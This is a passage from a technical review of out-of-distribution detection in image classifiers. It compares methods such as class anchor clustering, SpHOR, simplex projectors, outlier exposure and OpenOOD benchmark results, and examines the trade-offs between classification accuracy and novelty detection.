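The benefit for detection is harder to isolate than the cost in accuracy. DDU's lead over the ordinary network comes from both a different score and different features. Mukhoti and colleagues show that feature density separates handwritten digits from pictures of clothing in a constrained ResNet-18, but not in the older LeNet and VGG-16. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) reports that one method did no better than chance without the constraint. The unconstrained networks in both comparisons also lacked residual connections, so the architecture may explain part of the difference.

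### Class anchors and centre loss

Distance limits leave the network free to decide where each class goes. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2020), in *Class Anchor Clustering*, instead fix an anchor for each class in the space of logits. For three classes, the anchors are (10, 0, 0) for cat, (0, 10, 0) for dog and (0, 0, 10) for horse. If *d_j* is the distance from an image's logits to the anchor of class *j*, the loss for an image of class *y* is

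*log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(d_y − d_j)) + λ · d_y*,

with *λ* at 0.1. The first term is ordinary classification with distances in place of logits, and the second pulls the image towards its anchor.

A dog with logits (1, 9, 1) is 1.7 units from the dog anchor and 12.8 from each of the others, which makes the first term about 0.00003 and the second 0.17. The network already classifies this dog correctly, but training continues to remove the remaining variation between dogs. Because all the anchors are equally far apart, the network also can't place similar classes near each other. Miller and colleagues concede that this may limit how meaningful the features are.

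The CAC paper concludes from a chart that its method maintains the accuracy of an ordinary network, but a loss of a few tenths of a percentage point would be hard to see on that chart.

CAC's novelty score multiplies the distance to each anchor by one minus the probability of that class, and takes the smallest result. Contrary to what Miller and colleagues argue, inputs further from the anchors aren't always more likely to be rejected. Logits of (3, 4, 2) are 7 units from the dog anchor and score 1.8, while logits of (0, 30, 0) are 20 units away but score only 0.0004, because dog is so clearly the nearest class.

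Centre loss, an older method from face recognition, keeps the softmax loss and adds a penalty on each image's distance from its class centre. The network normally learns the centres during training. Miller and colleagues tested it with both learnt and fixed centres:

| Known classes | Centre loss, learnt centres | Centre loss, fixed centres | CAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six from CIFAR-10 | 76.3% | 78.6% | 80.3% |
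| 20 from Tiny ImageNet | 73.8% | 76.5% | 77.2% |

The figures are AUROCs. CAC's lead over centre loss with fixed centres is modest, and both look weaker when compared with a well-trained ordinary classifier. *SpHOR* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2025) lists AUROCs of 93.6% and 83.0% on the same two benchmarks for such a classifier, using the largest logit as the score.

### Features on a sphere

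Hyperspherical methods scale feature vectors to length 1, so that classes can differ only in direction. CIDER, for example, pulls each image towards its class's direction and pushes the class directions apart. SpHOR has a similar goal but trains in two stages. In the first, it computes the probability of class *c* as

*exp(z · μ_c / τ) / Σ_k exp(z · μ_k / τ)*,

where *z* is the image's unit vector, *μ_c* is the direction of class *c* and *τ* is a constant. A second term pushes the class directions towards right angles, to discourage classes from sharing features. SpHOR then discards these directions, freezes the network and trains an ordinary classifier on its features at their full length.

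Bahavan and colleagues measured accuracy on three sets of similar-looking classes, starting from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. They compared methods including Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, and SupCon, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes images of different classes apart.

| Training | Bird species | Car models | Aircraft models |
|---|---|---|---|
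| Ordinary | 85.2% | 89.3% | 80.2% |
| Ordinary with Mixup | 88.3% | 91.4% | 81.3% |
| SupCon | 78.2% | 91.8% | 88.9% |
| SpHOR without the right-angle term | 90.3% | 96.6% | 89.4% |
| SpHOR | 90.8% | 96.3% | 90.6% |

SpHOR is more accurate than ordinary training on all three datasets, but the right-angle term contributes little. Removing it changes accuracy by −1.2 to +0.3 points. Mixup and label smoothing, which softens the training labels, matter more. Without them in the first stage, SpHOR's average accuracy falls from 92.6% to 89.6%, still above the 87.0% for ordinary training with Mixup. The remaining gain could come from the spherical features, the two-stage training or the different learning rate.

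SupCon loses seven points on birds. It learns by comparing pairs of images within a batch, so it needs enough useful pairs. When Bahavan and colleagues cut the batch size from 64 to 16 on aircraft, SupCon's combined measure of classification and rejection fell from 72.4% to 62.9%, while SpHOR's rose from 78.7% to 81.8%. This shows that SupCon is sensitive to its training setup, but it doesn't establish why SupCon did badly on birds.

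### Fixed simplex layers

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, build the geometry into the layers by inserting a two-layer projector between the main network, or encoder, and the classifier. They freeze the projector's weights in the simplex pattern and scale its output to length 1. They discourage collapse in the encoder by rewarding distance between each image's features and those of its nearest neighbour in the batch. They also replace batch normalisation, which makes an image's features depend on the other images in the batch.

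The table compares three networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes and tested with the energy score on eight sets of novel images. The last column shows how much features vary within a class relative to the distance between classes, so a lower number means stronger neural collapse.

| Network | Accuracy, ordinary → modified | FPR95, ordinary → modified | Within-class variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 87.82% → 87.38% | 94.9% → 65.1% | 0.77 → 0.39 |
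| ResNet-18 | 84.62% → 83.86% | 97.4% → 69.7% | 1.11 → 0.34 |
| ViT-Tiny | 68.22% → 67.96% | 90.2% → 83.2% | 2.47 → 2.75 |

Accuracy falls by 0.26 to 0.76 points. With 5,000 test images, each figure has a sampling error of at least 0.4 points, so no single loss is conclusive, though accuracy fell in all three comparisons. The gains in detection are large, but they start from a very poor baseline. A random score has an FPR95 of 95%, so the energy score was no better than random on the ordinary VGG17 and worse than random on the ResNet-18.

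The frozen geometry probably does not cause the loss of accuracy. When Harun and colleagues let the VGG17's projector learn its weights, accuracy was 84.90%, about 2.5 points lower than with the frozen projector, and FPR95 rose to 74.0%.

Harun and colleagues also conclude that neural collapse harms "generalisation", by which they mean how well a new classifier trained on the network's features recognises the classes of other datasets, not accuracy on known inputs. In the modified VGG17, the error on these new classes is 42% with the encoder's features and 66% with the projector's, which are more collapsed. On known classes, the projector's features give higher accuracy, 87.4% compared with 84.5% for the encoder's, and they are also better for detection.

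### Does tighter clustering help or harm detection?

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, May 2026) reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion about detection. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without centre loss. Centre loss raised accuracy from 93.11% to 93.40% but lowered the average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%. Ray concludes that tight clusters harm detection.

| | Harun and colleagues | Ray |
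|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 100 from ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
| What tightens the clusters | Frozen simplex layers and unit-length features | Centre loss |
| Novelty score | Energy | Mahalanobis distance, similarity to class means and softmax entropy, combined by a small network |
| Novel images used to train the detector | None | House numbers and random noise |
| Change in accuracy | −0.3 to −0.8 points | +0.3 points |
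| Change in detection | FPR95 7 to 30 points lower | AUROC 1.2 points lower |

Ray's result is too uncertain to contradict anything, because the comparison used only one random seed. When Ray repeated the version with centre loss on five seeds, its average AUROC ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. If the other version varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which is as large as the reported effect.

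Harun and colleagues' evidence that collapse itself improves detection has gaps too. Across the layers of one VGG17, stronger collapse went with better detection, with a correlation of 0.77, but deeper layers differ in other ways as well. In the ViT-Tiny, detection improved although collapse weakened. Their tests of different projectors on the VGG17 also break the pattern:

| Projector | Within-class variation | FPR95 |
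|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 0.393 | 65.1% |
| One layer | 0.375 | 87.4% |
| Wider | 0.320 | 69.7% |

The least collapsed of the three detects best.

The two conclusions would be compatible even if both effects were real, because neither kind of training controls where novel inputs land. Suppose the features of dogs have a standard deviation of 1, and a wolf lies 4 units from their mean. Training then shrinks the standard deviation to 0.25. If the wolf stays at 4 units, it is now 16 standard deviations away and much easier to detect. If it moves to 1 unit, it is still 4 standard deviations away and no easier to detect. If it moves to 0.5, it is only 2 standard deviations away and harder to detect. Tighter clusters therefore improve detection only when training shrinks the spread of the known class by a larger factor than its distance to novel inputs.

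### Magnitude collapse

van den Bergh and colleagues identified a further kind of collapse, which affects the length of the feature vectors. It arises with the Objectosphere loss, which shortens the feature vectors of outliers, and with outlier exposure, which does so indirectly. A vector of length zero gives equal logits, and therefore the uniform output that outlier exposure asks for, if the final layer has no bias.

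Accuracy can fall when the outliers resemble a known class. If the network can't easily distinguish wolves from dogs, shortening the wolves' feature vectors also shortens the dogs'. The dogs' features then move towards the origin, where they overlap with those of outliers and other known classes. Shortening a vector doesn't by itself change the predicted class, but it means a smaller error can change it. Two feature vectors 30 degrees apart are 5.2 units apart when their length is 10, and only 0.5 units when it is 1. Van den Bergh and colleagues call this magnitude collapse.

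A background class avoids the pull towards the origin because it trains the network to be confident about outliers as well. Without a bias, the gap between the two largest logits is *‖a‖ · δ*, where *δ* depends on the final layer's weights and the direction of *a*. The largest probability is sure to exceed 1 − *ε* if

*‖a‖ > [log((1 − ε)/ε) + log(C − 1)] / δ*,

where *C* is the number of outputs. With three outputs and *δ* at 0.5, a length of 10.6 is enough for 99% confidence. Weight decay tends to keep *δ* small, so the network needs long vectors for known images and outliers alike.

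Van den Bergh and colleagues tested this by combining five training losses with five post-processors. They used small tests based on CIFAR and three larger ones, P1 to P3, based on ImageNet. The outliers are unlike the known classes in P1 and similar to them in P2 and P3. Classification accuracy was as follows.

| Training loss | CIFAR, 50 novel classes | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% | 85.7% |
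| ARPL | 97.2% | 78.2% | 75.4% | 86.5% |
| Background class | 97.7% | 78.4% | 76.9% | 85.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 97.6% | 78.1% | 74.3% | 84.6% |
| Objectosphere | 97.4% | 78.3% | 74.9% | 84.9% |

Outlier exposure and Objectosphere lose accuracy only on P3, by 1.1 and 0.8 points. On P2 they are slightly more accurate than ordinary training, but the background class gains far more from the same outliers.

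The grid for P3 shows how each loss interacts with each post-processor. Each figure is the area under a curve that plots the correct classification rate against the share of novel images accepted, so it covers both classification and rejection.

| Training loss | Largest softmax probability | Largest logit | OpenMax | PostMax | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.1% | 77.9% | 77.9% | 78.9% | 78.8% |
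| ARPL | 78.4% | 78.4% | 78.3% | 79.3% | 79.2% |
| Background class | 77.8% | 78.7% | 78.5% | 79.7% | 79.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 77.7% | 77.0% | 77.8% | 77.0% | 77.8% |
| Objectosphere | 78.1% | 77.6% | 78.0% | 76.9% | 78.3% |

PostMax improves the first three networks and makes the last two worse. Because its score depends on the length of the feature vector, it is especially sensitive to training that distorts that length. This problem does not show up on the small benchmark, where outlier exposure raised the same measure from 90.4% to 96.2% with 50 novel CIFAR classes and the softmax score.

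As a remedy, van den Bergh and colleagues recommend training with a background class and then applying a post-processor that uses feature length, such as PostMax or GHOST. The system takes both the label and the novelty score from the known classes' outputs and ignores the background output.

The second stage is essential. On P3, at a threshold chosen beforehand, the background-class network handled 70.7% of known and novel images correctly with the softmax score, and the ordinary network handled 78.2%. With PostMax, the figures were 79.4% and 79.1%. When both networks use PostMax, the background class therefore adds only 0.3 points on this measure and 0.8 on the area measure. The gain is larger on P2, where the area is 72.2% with the background class and 69.1% without it when both networks use GHOST.

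Average accuracy can hide much larger drops in individual classes. Van den Bergh and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with the letters a to m as outliers, some of which look like digits: a handwritten "l" or "i" can pass for a 1. At the chosen threshold, the ordinary network accepted and correctly labelled 94% to 98% of the 1s, depending on the post-processor. The range was 66% to 87% with outlier exposure and 58% to 89% with Objectosphere. Van den Bergh and colleagues write that the other loss functions kept every digit above 83%, but in their table the background class has a range of 67% to 95% on the 1s. The background class prevents magnitude collapse, but with some post-processors the network still rejects or mislabels about a third of the 1s.

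## How much accuracy is lost in controlled comparisons?

The losses described so far come from experiments with different networks, datasets and training schedules, so they are hard to compare. A controlled comparison keeps these fixed and changes only the method. The largest such comparison is the 2023 benchmark OpenOOD v1.5, where accuracy losses on CIFAR-100 range from almost nothing to more than 15 points. Newer methods have appeared since, but the OpenOOD leaderboard page, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), still covers v1.5.

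Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 three times with each method, for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) each time. They used each method's own settings where its developers had published them, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. The far-novelty images showed digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The ordinary network had an AUROC of 77.76% on these images, using its largest softmax probability as the score. The last column shows each method's difference from that figure.

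| Method | Accuracy, with standard deviation | Change in accuracy | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.25% ± 0.10 | – | – |
| VOS | 77.20% ± 0.10 | −0.05 | +3.56 |
| Outlier exposure | 76.84% ± 0.42 | −0.41 | +3.65 |
| ConfBranch | 76.59% ± 0.27 | −0.66 | −8.86 |
| LogitNorm | 76.34% ± 0.17 | −0.91 | +3.77 |
| MCD | 75.83% ± 0.04 | −1.42 | −3.04 |
| Generalized ODIN | 74.46% ± 0.04 | −2.79 | +7.91 |
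| ARPL | 70.70% ± 1.08 | −6.55 | −4.07 |
| CSI | 61.60% ± 0.46 | −15.65 | −11.45 |

(VOS trains on artificial outliers, ConfBranch adds an output that estimates confidence, and MCD trains two output branches to disagree about outliers.)

Methods that lost more accuracy did not generally detect novelty better. CSI and ARPL lost the most accuracy and also detected far novelty worse than the ordinary network did. Generalized ODIN lost accuracy but improved detection. It is the only method in the table that beats a nearest-neighbour score on the ordinary network, which reached 82.4% without reducing accuracy.

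CSI's result probably doesn't apply to the version that learns from labels. In *OpenOOD*, the benchmark's first edition, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured 61.2% accuracy with a fully unsupervised version of CSI. The v1.5 figure is so close that it probably comes from the same version of CSI. If so, most of the loss comes from learning features without labels.

### Are most losses within one point?

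Zhang and colleagues conclude that most training methods lose less than 1% of accuracy. Across three datasets, 17 of 29 results stay within one point. On CIFAR-100, only five of the 12 methods with a reported accuracy do so. Four of these are in the table, and the fifth is MOS, which sorts the classes into groups and loses 0.27 points. Among the other seven, rotation prediction loses 1.22 points, MixOE 2.12 and UDG 5.71. The conclusion holds better on the larger datasets, with eight of 11 methods staying within a point on ImageNet-200 and four of six on the full ImageNet.

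Losing one point of accuracy also increases errors proportionally more on datasets where the ordinary network makes fewer of them. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network mislabels only 4.94% of images, so losing a point means about 20% more errors. ARPL loses 1.40 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.55 on CIFAR-100, but in both cases the number of errors rises by just under 30%.

Some of the smallest losses could be chance, because accuracy varies between runs of the same method. With three runs each, the difference between two averages has a standard error of

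*√((s₁² + s₂²) / 3)*,

where *s₁* and *s₂* are the standard deviations. For LogitNorm on CIFAR-100 this gives 0.11 points, so its loss of 0.91 is eight times the standard error and almost certainly real. For outlier exposure it gives 0.25, so the loss of 0.41 could easily be chance. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread well, so these calculations are only a rough guide.

### The ImageNet results

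ImageNet-200 has 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Zhang and colleagues again trained a ResNet-18 from scratch three times with each method. For the full ImageNet, they used a ResNet-50 and only one run per method. The first row shows the ordinary network's results, and the other rows show how many points each method's results differ from those.

| Method | ImageNet-200 accuracy | ImageNet-200 far AUROC | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet far AUROC |
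|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.37% | 90.13% | 76.18% | 85.23% |
| Rotation prediction | 0.00 | +2.43 | +0.37 | +4.77 |
| LogitNorm | −0.33 | +2.91 | +0.27 | +6.31 |
| ConfBranch | −0.45 | +0.30 | −0.55 | −1.29 |
| MOS | −0.77 | −9.67 | −3.37 | −2.48 |
| Generalized ODIN | −1.81 | +2.20 | −1.33 | +0.28 |
| ARPL | −2.42 | −0.90 | −0.31 | +0.27 |
| VOS | −0.14 | +0.87 | Not tested | Not tested |
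| MCD | −0.25 | −1.19 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Outlier exposure | −0.55 | −1.11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| UDG | −18.26 | −8.04 | Not tested | Not tested |

UDG loses by far the most accuracy. It falls to 68.11% on ImageNet-200, making more than twice as many errors as the ordinary network, and its detection also gets worse. UDG clusters unlabelled images to filter out any that belong to known classes. Here the unlabelled images came from the other 800 ImageNet classes, many of which resemble the known ones. The clustering may have grouped the two together, although the benchmark doesn't test this.

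Two of the strongest detectors, NPOS and CIDER, have no reported accuracy, so their effect on classification accuracy is unknown. Both train the network without a final linear layer, and their official code doesn't include a way to measure accuracy. On ImageNet-200, NPOS has a far-novelty AUROC of 94.5%, higher than that of any scoring or editing method. On the full ImageNet, CIDER has the highest far-novelty AUROC of any training-time method, 92.2%.

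### The choice of outliers

The two editions of the benchmark give very different accuracies on CIFAR-100 for methods that train on outliers.

| Method | Trains on outliers? | 2022 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 77.1% | 77.25% |
| Generalized ODIN | No | 74.5% | 74.46% |
| ARPL | No | 71.7% | 70.70% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 51.4% | 76.84% |
| MCD | Yes | 77.8% | 75.83% |
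| UDG | Yes | 77.2% | 71.54% |

The most likely reason is the choice of outliers. In 2022, Yang and colleagues used the whole Tiny ImageNet training set, which includes objects from the known classes. Outlier exposure would train the network to be uncertain about some of the objects it was also learning to label. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues used 597 ImageNet classes, after removing those related to the CIFAR classes. UDG did better with the mixed set, which makes sense because it is designed to filter out known images. Other details also changed between the editions, so the outliers may not explain the whole difference. The 2022 figures come from single runs, but a gap of 25 points is too large to be ordinary variation between runs.

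The 2022 edition also gives separate accuracies for methods that modify a finished network, which the 2023 edition does not. Accuracy is 77.1% for the unmodified network, 76.6% for DICE, 75.8% for ReAct and only 56.1% for OpenMax. The OpenMax figure probably counts images from known classes as errors when OpenMax labels them "unknown".

### Extra training can hide a loss

Rotation prediction and LogitNorm are both slightly more accurate than the ordinary network on the full ImageNet, but the comparison may favour them. The ordinary network was a public model trained for 90 epochs. For the other methods, Zhang and colleagues used official trained models where they could, and otherwise fine-tuned the public model for another 30 epochs. According to Xu and colleagues, LogitNorm had these extra epochs.

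Extra training can raise accuracy by itself. When Xu and colleagues trained the public model for ten more epochs without a novelty method, its accuracy rose from 76.13% to 76.84%. (The starting figure differs slightly from 76.18%, probably because the benchmark sets aside 5,000 of the 50,000 test images for tuning.) Against this longer-trained network, LogitNorm's 0.27-point gain becomes a 0.39-point loss, and rotation prediction's 0.37-point gain becomes a 0.29-point loss.

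These corrected figures are still approximate, because the two groups used different learning rates and numbers of extra epochs. A proper control would train the ordinary network for the same 30 epochs with the same settings. A more accurate baseline can also be much worse at detecting novelty, as Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) found in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* for later versions of the public models.

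Xu and colleagues used the extra epochs to test ISH, the training-time variant of SCALE. ISH makes predictions and computes the loss as usual, but when it updates the final layer's weights, it multiplies each image's activations by SCALE's factor, exp(*r*). Images with a large factor, which the researchers take to be the most typical of the known classes, have more influence on those weights. The table shows the results with SCALE as the detector.

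| Network | Extra epochs | Accuracy | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 0 | 76.13% | 81.36% | 96.53% |
| Ordinary training continued | 10 | 76.84% | 82.67% | 96.24% |
| ISH | 10 | 76.74% | 84.01% | 96.79% |

ISH is 0.10 points less accurate than an ordinary network with the same amount of training, and 0.61 points more accurate than the public model, which was trained for fewer epochs. With 50,000 test images, each figure has a sampling error of about 0.2 points, so the 0.10-point difference isn't clear evidence of a loss. The extra epochs also account for about half of the improvement in near-novelty detection. Some of the rest could come from ISH's lower weight decay, which Xu and colleagues found helpful for detection, unless the ordinary network was trained with it too.

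### Why do different methods lead on small and large datasets?

Training-time methods led on CIFAR-10, where LogitNorm had an AUROC of 92.3% on near novelty and 96.7% on far novelty, compared with at most 90.6% and 93.5% for detectors on the ordinary network. On the full ImageNet, the editing method ASH was ahead with 78.2% and 95.7%, compared with at most 76.5% and 92.2% for training-time methods.

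Zhang and colleagues suggest that training-time methods may need larger models or longer training on large datasets. The short fine-tuning could also explain some of the difference, since thirty epochs at a low learning rate may leave a network close to its starting weights. That would limit both the gain in novelty detection and the loss of accuracy. ARPL fits this explanation, losing 6.55 points on CIFAR-100 and only 0.31 on ImageNet, but MOS loses the most on ImageNet.

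The results on ImageNet-200 suggest that fine-tuning is not the whole explanation. All the methods there used networks trained from scratch, as on CIFAR, but the training-time methods no longer had a clear lead. On far novelty, NPOS scored slightly higher than ASH (94.5% against 93.9%) and LogitNorm slightly lower (93.0%). Something about the data, such as the number of classes or the size of the images, probably matters too.

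Guglielmo and Masana found that ASH fails on vision transformers, so its lead may not hold for large datasets in general. It also does badly on CIFAR-10, where its far-novelty AUROC is 78.5%, compared with 90.7% for the largest softmax probability.

Outlier exposure's advantage on CIFAR-100 is on near novelty, where its AUROC is 88.3%, compared with 81.1% for the largest logit on the ordinary network. One of the two near-novelty test sets is Tiny ImageNet, and the training outliers are similar pictures from other ImageNet classes. On far novelty, where the test images look nothing like the outliers, it does no better than a nearest-neighbour score on the ordinary network. It has no result on the full ImageNet because suitable outliers that don't overlap with the test images are hard to find.

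### The 2019 study with 500 ImageNet classes

Roady and colleagues had already compared training methods on larger datasets in 2019. They trained a ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 500 and on scenes from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. They also trained networks on 217 classes from Places. For each dataset, they combined three kinds of training with six detectors:

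- ordinary training
- a separate yes-or-no output for each class
- training with outliers from the other dataset, using the entropic open-set loss and a penalty based on feature length

They don't list an accuracy for every network, but they report the area under the curve of correct classification rate against novel images accepted, both raw and divided by accuracy. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an estimate of the accuracy. The AUROCs below are for the ImageNet networks, with the largest output probability as the score.

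| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Places accuracy | AUROC, other ImageNet classes | AUROC, Places scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.4% | 52.6% | 78.5% | 82.3% |
| Yes-or-no outputs | 65.0% | 50.5% | 69.8% | 73.7% |
| With outliers | 75.6% | 55.8% | 79.5% | 91.0% |

Accuracy on ImageNet fell by about ten points with the yes-or-no outputs, although Roady and colleagues had weighted the training loss to keep accuracy comparable. Novelty detection was also worse. The same change slightly improved Shah's leaf classifier, which had only five classes. With 500 ImageNet classes, each output has to distinguish one class from 499 others, which may be why the change worked so much worse there.

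Training with outliers didn't reduce accuracy on either dataset. It improved detection of Places scenes by almost nine points, but the training outliers also came from Places. On unseen ImageNet classes, the gain was only one point.

In the journal version, *Are open set classification methods effective on large-scale datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2020) separated the two uses of Places by training with indoor scenes and testing with outdoor ones, and revised many of the results. When the novel inputs are random noise, the best detector separates them almost perfectly, so the area under the curve is close to the accuracy. The area is 0.787 for ordinary training, 0.784 with outliers and 0.650 with yes-or-no outputs, which implies that yes-or-no outputs lose about 14 points. But the noise figures for yes-or-no outputs are unchanged from 2019, while those for ordinary training are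 higher and the stated weight decay is different, so the earlier estimate of ten points is probably fairer.

Roady and colleagues write that training with outliers hurt only the Mahalanobis distance detector, but their table also shows declines for other detectors. With OpenMax, the area under the curve fell from 0.712 to 0.672 on outdoor scenes, and with the softmax score, it fell from 0.786 to 0.751 on noise. On unseen ImageNet classes, the hardest test, the softmax score's area improved from 0.688 to 0.717.

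### Four training objectives compared in 2026

A newer comparison avoids the problem of unequal training. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with four objectives for the same number of epochs. They tuned each objective for accuracy on separate validation images and ran it five times.

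The first objective is cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss. Prototype loss replaces logits with distances to a learned point for each class, and adds a small centre loss. Average precision loss trains each class's output to rank images of that class above all other images. Triplet loss compares three images at a time. The table lists AUROCs for near novelty, then far novelty.

| Objective | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUROC | ImageNet-200 accuracy | AUROC |
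|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.95% | 88.2% / 91.0% | 77.10% | 80.9% / 80.5% | 86.66% | 83.5% / 91.2% |
| Prototype | 95.06% | 87.9% / 91.3% | 78.18% | 80.0% / 79.9% | 86.07% | 80.8% / 89.7% |
| Average precision | 94.93% | 88.8% / 92.3% | 77.21% | 79.3% / 77.7% | 86.71% | 82.5% / 90.5% |
| Triplet | 93.56% | 88.9% / 92.3% | 69.00% | 77.0% / 80.5% | 68.12% | 74.4% / 84.7% |

The cross-entropy accuracies are all within 0.3 points of the ordinary network's in OpenOOD v1.5. Differences of that size between papers therefore mean little.

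Prototype loss was 1.08 points more accurate than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 and 0.59 points less accurate on ImageNet-200. Both differences are more than three times their standard error, so they are probably real. Its AUROC was lower than cross-entropy's on both datasets, even though its accuracy was higher on CIFAR-100. Average precision loss matched cross-entropy's accuracy on all three datasets but detected novelty better only on CIFAR-10. Genç and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy is the most reliable default. But each objective used its own detector, so the AUROCs don't isolate the effect of training.

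Triplet loss lost 1.4 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, 8.1 on CIFAR-100 and 18.5 on ImageNet-200. For an image *x*, another image *p* of the same class and an image *n* of a different class, the loss is

*max(0, D(x, p) − D(x, n) + 1)*,

where *D* is the squared distance between two feature vectors. If *D(x, p)* is 2 and *D(x, n)* is 2.5, the loss is 0.5. Once *D(x, n)* reaches 3, the loss is zero and the network learns nothing more from those three images.

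Genç and colleagues suggest that useful triplets are harder to find when there are many classes. In a random batch of 128 images, each image has on average about 13 others of its class on CIFAR-10, but only 1.3 on CIFAR-100. If the triplets came from such batches, the shortage of same-class images could explain the larger loss on CIFAR-100. It doesn't explain the further fall on ImageNet-200, where batches of 256 images and 200 classes also give an average of 1.3.

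The way the network assigns labels may also lower accuracy. With triplet loss, the network gives a test image the label of the closest training image, so one unusual training image can cause an error. Training an ordinary linear layer on the same features would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from this rule and how much from the features.

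## Does a detector on an unmodified model depend on how the model was trained?

It does, and the effect can be large. The comparisons so far used one ordinary network per dataset as the baseline, but developers train such networks in many ways. Some training methods that raise accuracy leave novelty detection intact, while others nearly destroy it, even with the same detector and network design.

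### The case for simply training a better classifier

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) argue that novelty detection may need only a good classifier. If they are right, there is little reason to use a special loss or layer that lowers accuracy.

Their first evidence is a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and AUROC, which they found by training a small convolutional network on several benchmarks, using ordinary training and two versions of ARPL. This figure probably overstates the link, because it pools datasets of very different difficulty. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and unfamiliar digits are easy to reject, while both tasks are hard on Tiny ImageNet. The two measures would therefore rise together across datasets even if a better classifier didn't help detection on any single one.

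Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet test avoids this problem because every network has the same known classes. They tested public networks of several designs on 1,000 novel classes that resemble the known ones and 1,000 that are less similar. The correlation between classification accuracy and novelty detection was 0.88 on the similar classes and 0.63 on the others. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 on both sets. But ResNets come in different sizes, so this could mean larger networks do both tasks better, whatever their training.

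A second experiment is more convincing because it kept the small network's design and improved only its training. Vaze and colleagues trained it for longer, with stronger augmentation, label smoothing and a better learning-rate schedule. With 20 known classes from Tiny ImageNet, the largest softmax probability reached an AUROC of 82.7%, compared with 57.7% in earlier published work. Averaged over six benchmarks, the largest logit came within 0.1 points of an ARPL network with the same training improvements. Papers on special training methods often leave out classification accuracy, so some of their reported gains may come from better classification.

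Wang and colleagues compared methods from the open-set and OOD traditions. Outlier exposure raised the softmax score's average AUROC from 93.4% to 98.6% on CIFAR-10, but it often made detection worse on larger datasets, which is another reason not to modify the model. The table shows AUROCs for a ResNet-50 with the largest logit as the score, first for novel classes that are easy to tell from the known ones and then for hard ones.

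| Training | ImageNet | Bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.3% / 75.1% | 88.3% / 79.3% |
| Outlier exposure with photographs of places | 82.4% / 75.6% | 79.2% / 73.8% |
| Outlier exposure with general web photographs | 79.4% / 72.6% | 75.2% / 70.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the success on CIFAR-10 largely to overlap between the training outliers and the novel test images. For larger datasets, they found it hard to choose outliers that cover everything a classifier might be given.

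Vaze and colleagues also give a theoretical argument based on calibration. A calibrated network is right, for example, 80% of the time when it gives its prediction a probability of 80%. With unlimited data, the ordinary classification loss leads to perfect calibration. A network with a lower test error should be closer to that ideal, so its low probabilities should be a better sign that something is wrong.

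The argument has two weak steps. Calibration concerns only inputs from known classes, so a perfectly calibrated network could still classify a car as a dog with full confidence if it wasn't trained on cars. A later study of ResNet-50s also shows that a more accurate network isn't always better calibrated.

### Fifty-six versions of one network

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 networks, using only ResNet-50s to remove the effect of network size. All were trained on ImageNet, but with different recipes. These included 22 forms of data augmentation, 15 settings of adversarial training, seven contrastive or self-supervised methods, and ten modern recipes that combine several techniques. The eight novelty datasets ranged from near novelty, such as NINCO, to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

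Among models with accuracy up to the ordinary network's 76.19%, detection improved with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures rank the models in the same order, and −1 means that they rank them in opposite orders.) Above 76.19%, the correlation was −0.08. The pattern was similar for near and far novelty.

The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* lists an average AUROC for each network, over all 21 detectors and eight datasets. These are some of the networks at or above the ordinary one's accuracy:

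| Training | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.19% | 89.1% |
| Mixup | 77.55% | 84.1% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.7% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.7% |
| timm A2 | 79.86% | 86.7% |
| timm A1h | 80.15% | 75.7% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 74.3% |

The last three are modern combined recipes from two software libraries. AugMix and Mixup have almost the same accuracy, but their AUROCs differ by more than five points. The AUROCs of A2 and A1h differ by 11 points.

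The same list undermines the calibration argument. The average gap between a network's predicted probability and its accuracy is 3.6 points for the ordinary network and 41.3 for TorchVision 2, the most accurate of the 56. Calibration is also a poor guide to detection, because its correlation with AUROC is weak overall and comes almost entirely from the adversarially trained networks.

### How strong is the decline?

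A correlation of −0.08 is very weak. Squaring it shows that accuracy accounts for under 1% of the variation in the ranking. Krumpl and colleagues report that the correlation is highly significant, but their calculation includes a separate result for every detector and kind of novelty. Results from the same network aren't independent, so the significance test overstates the evidence.

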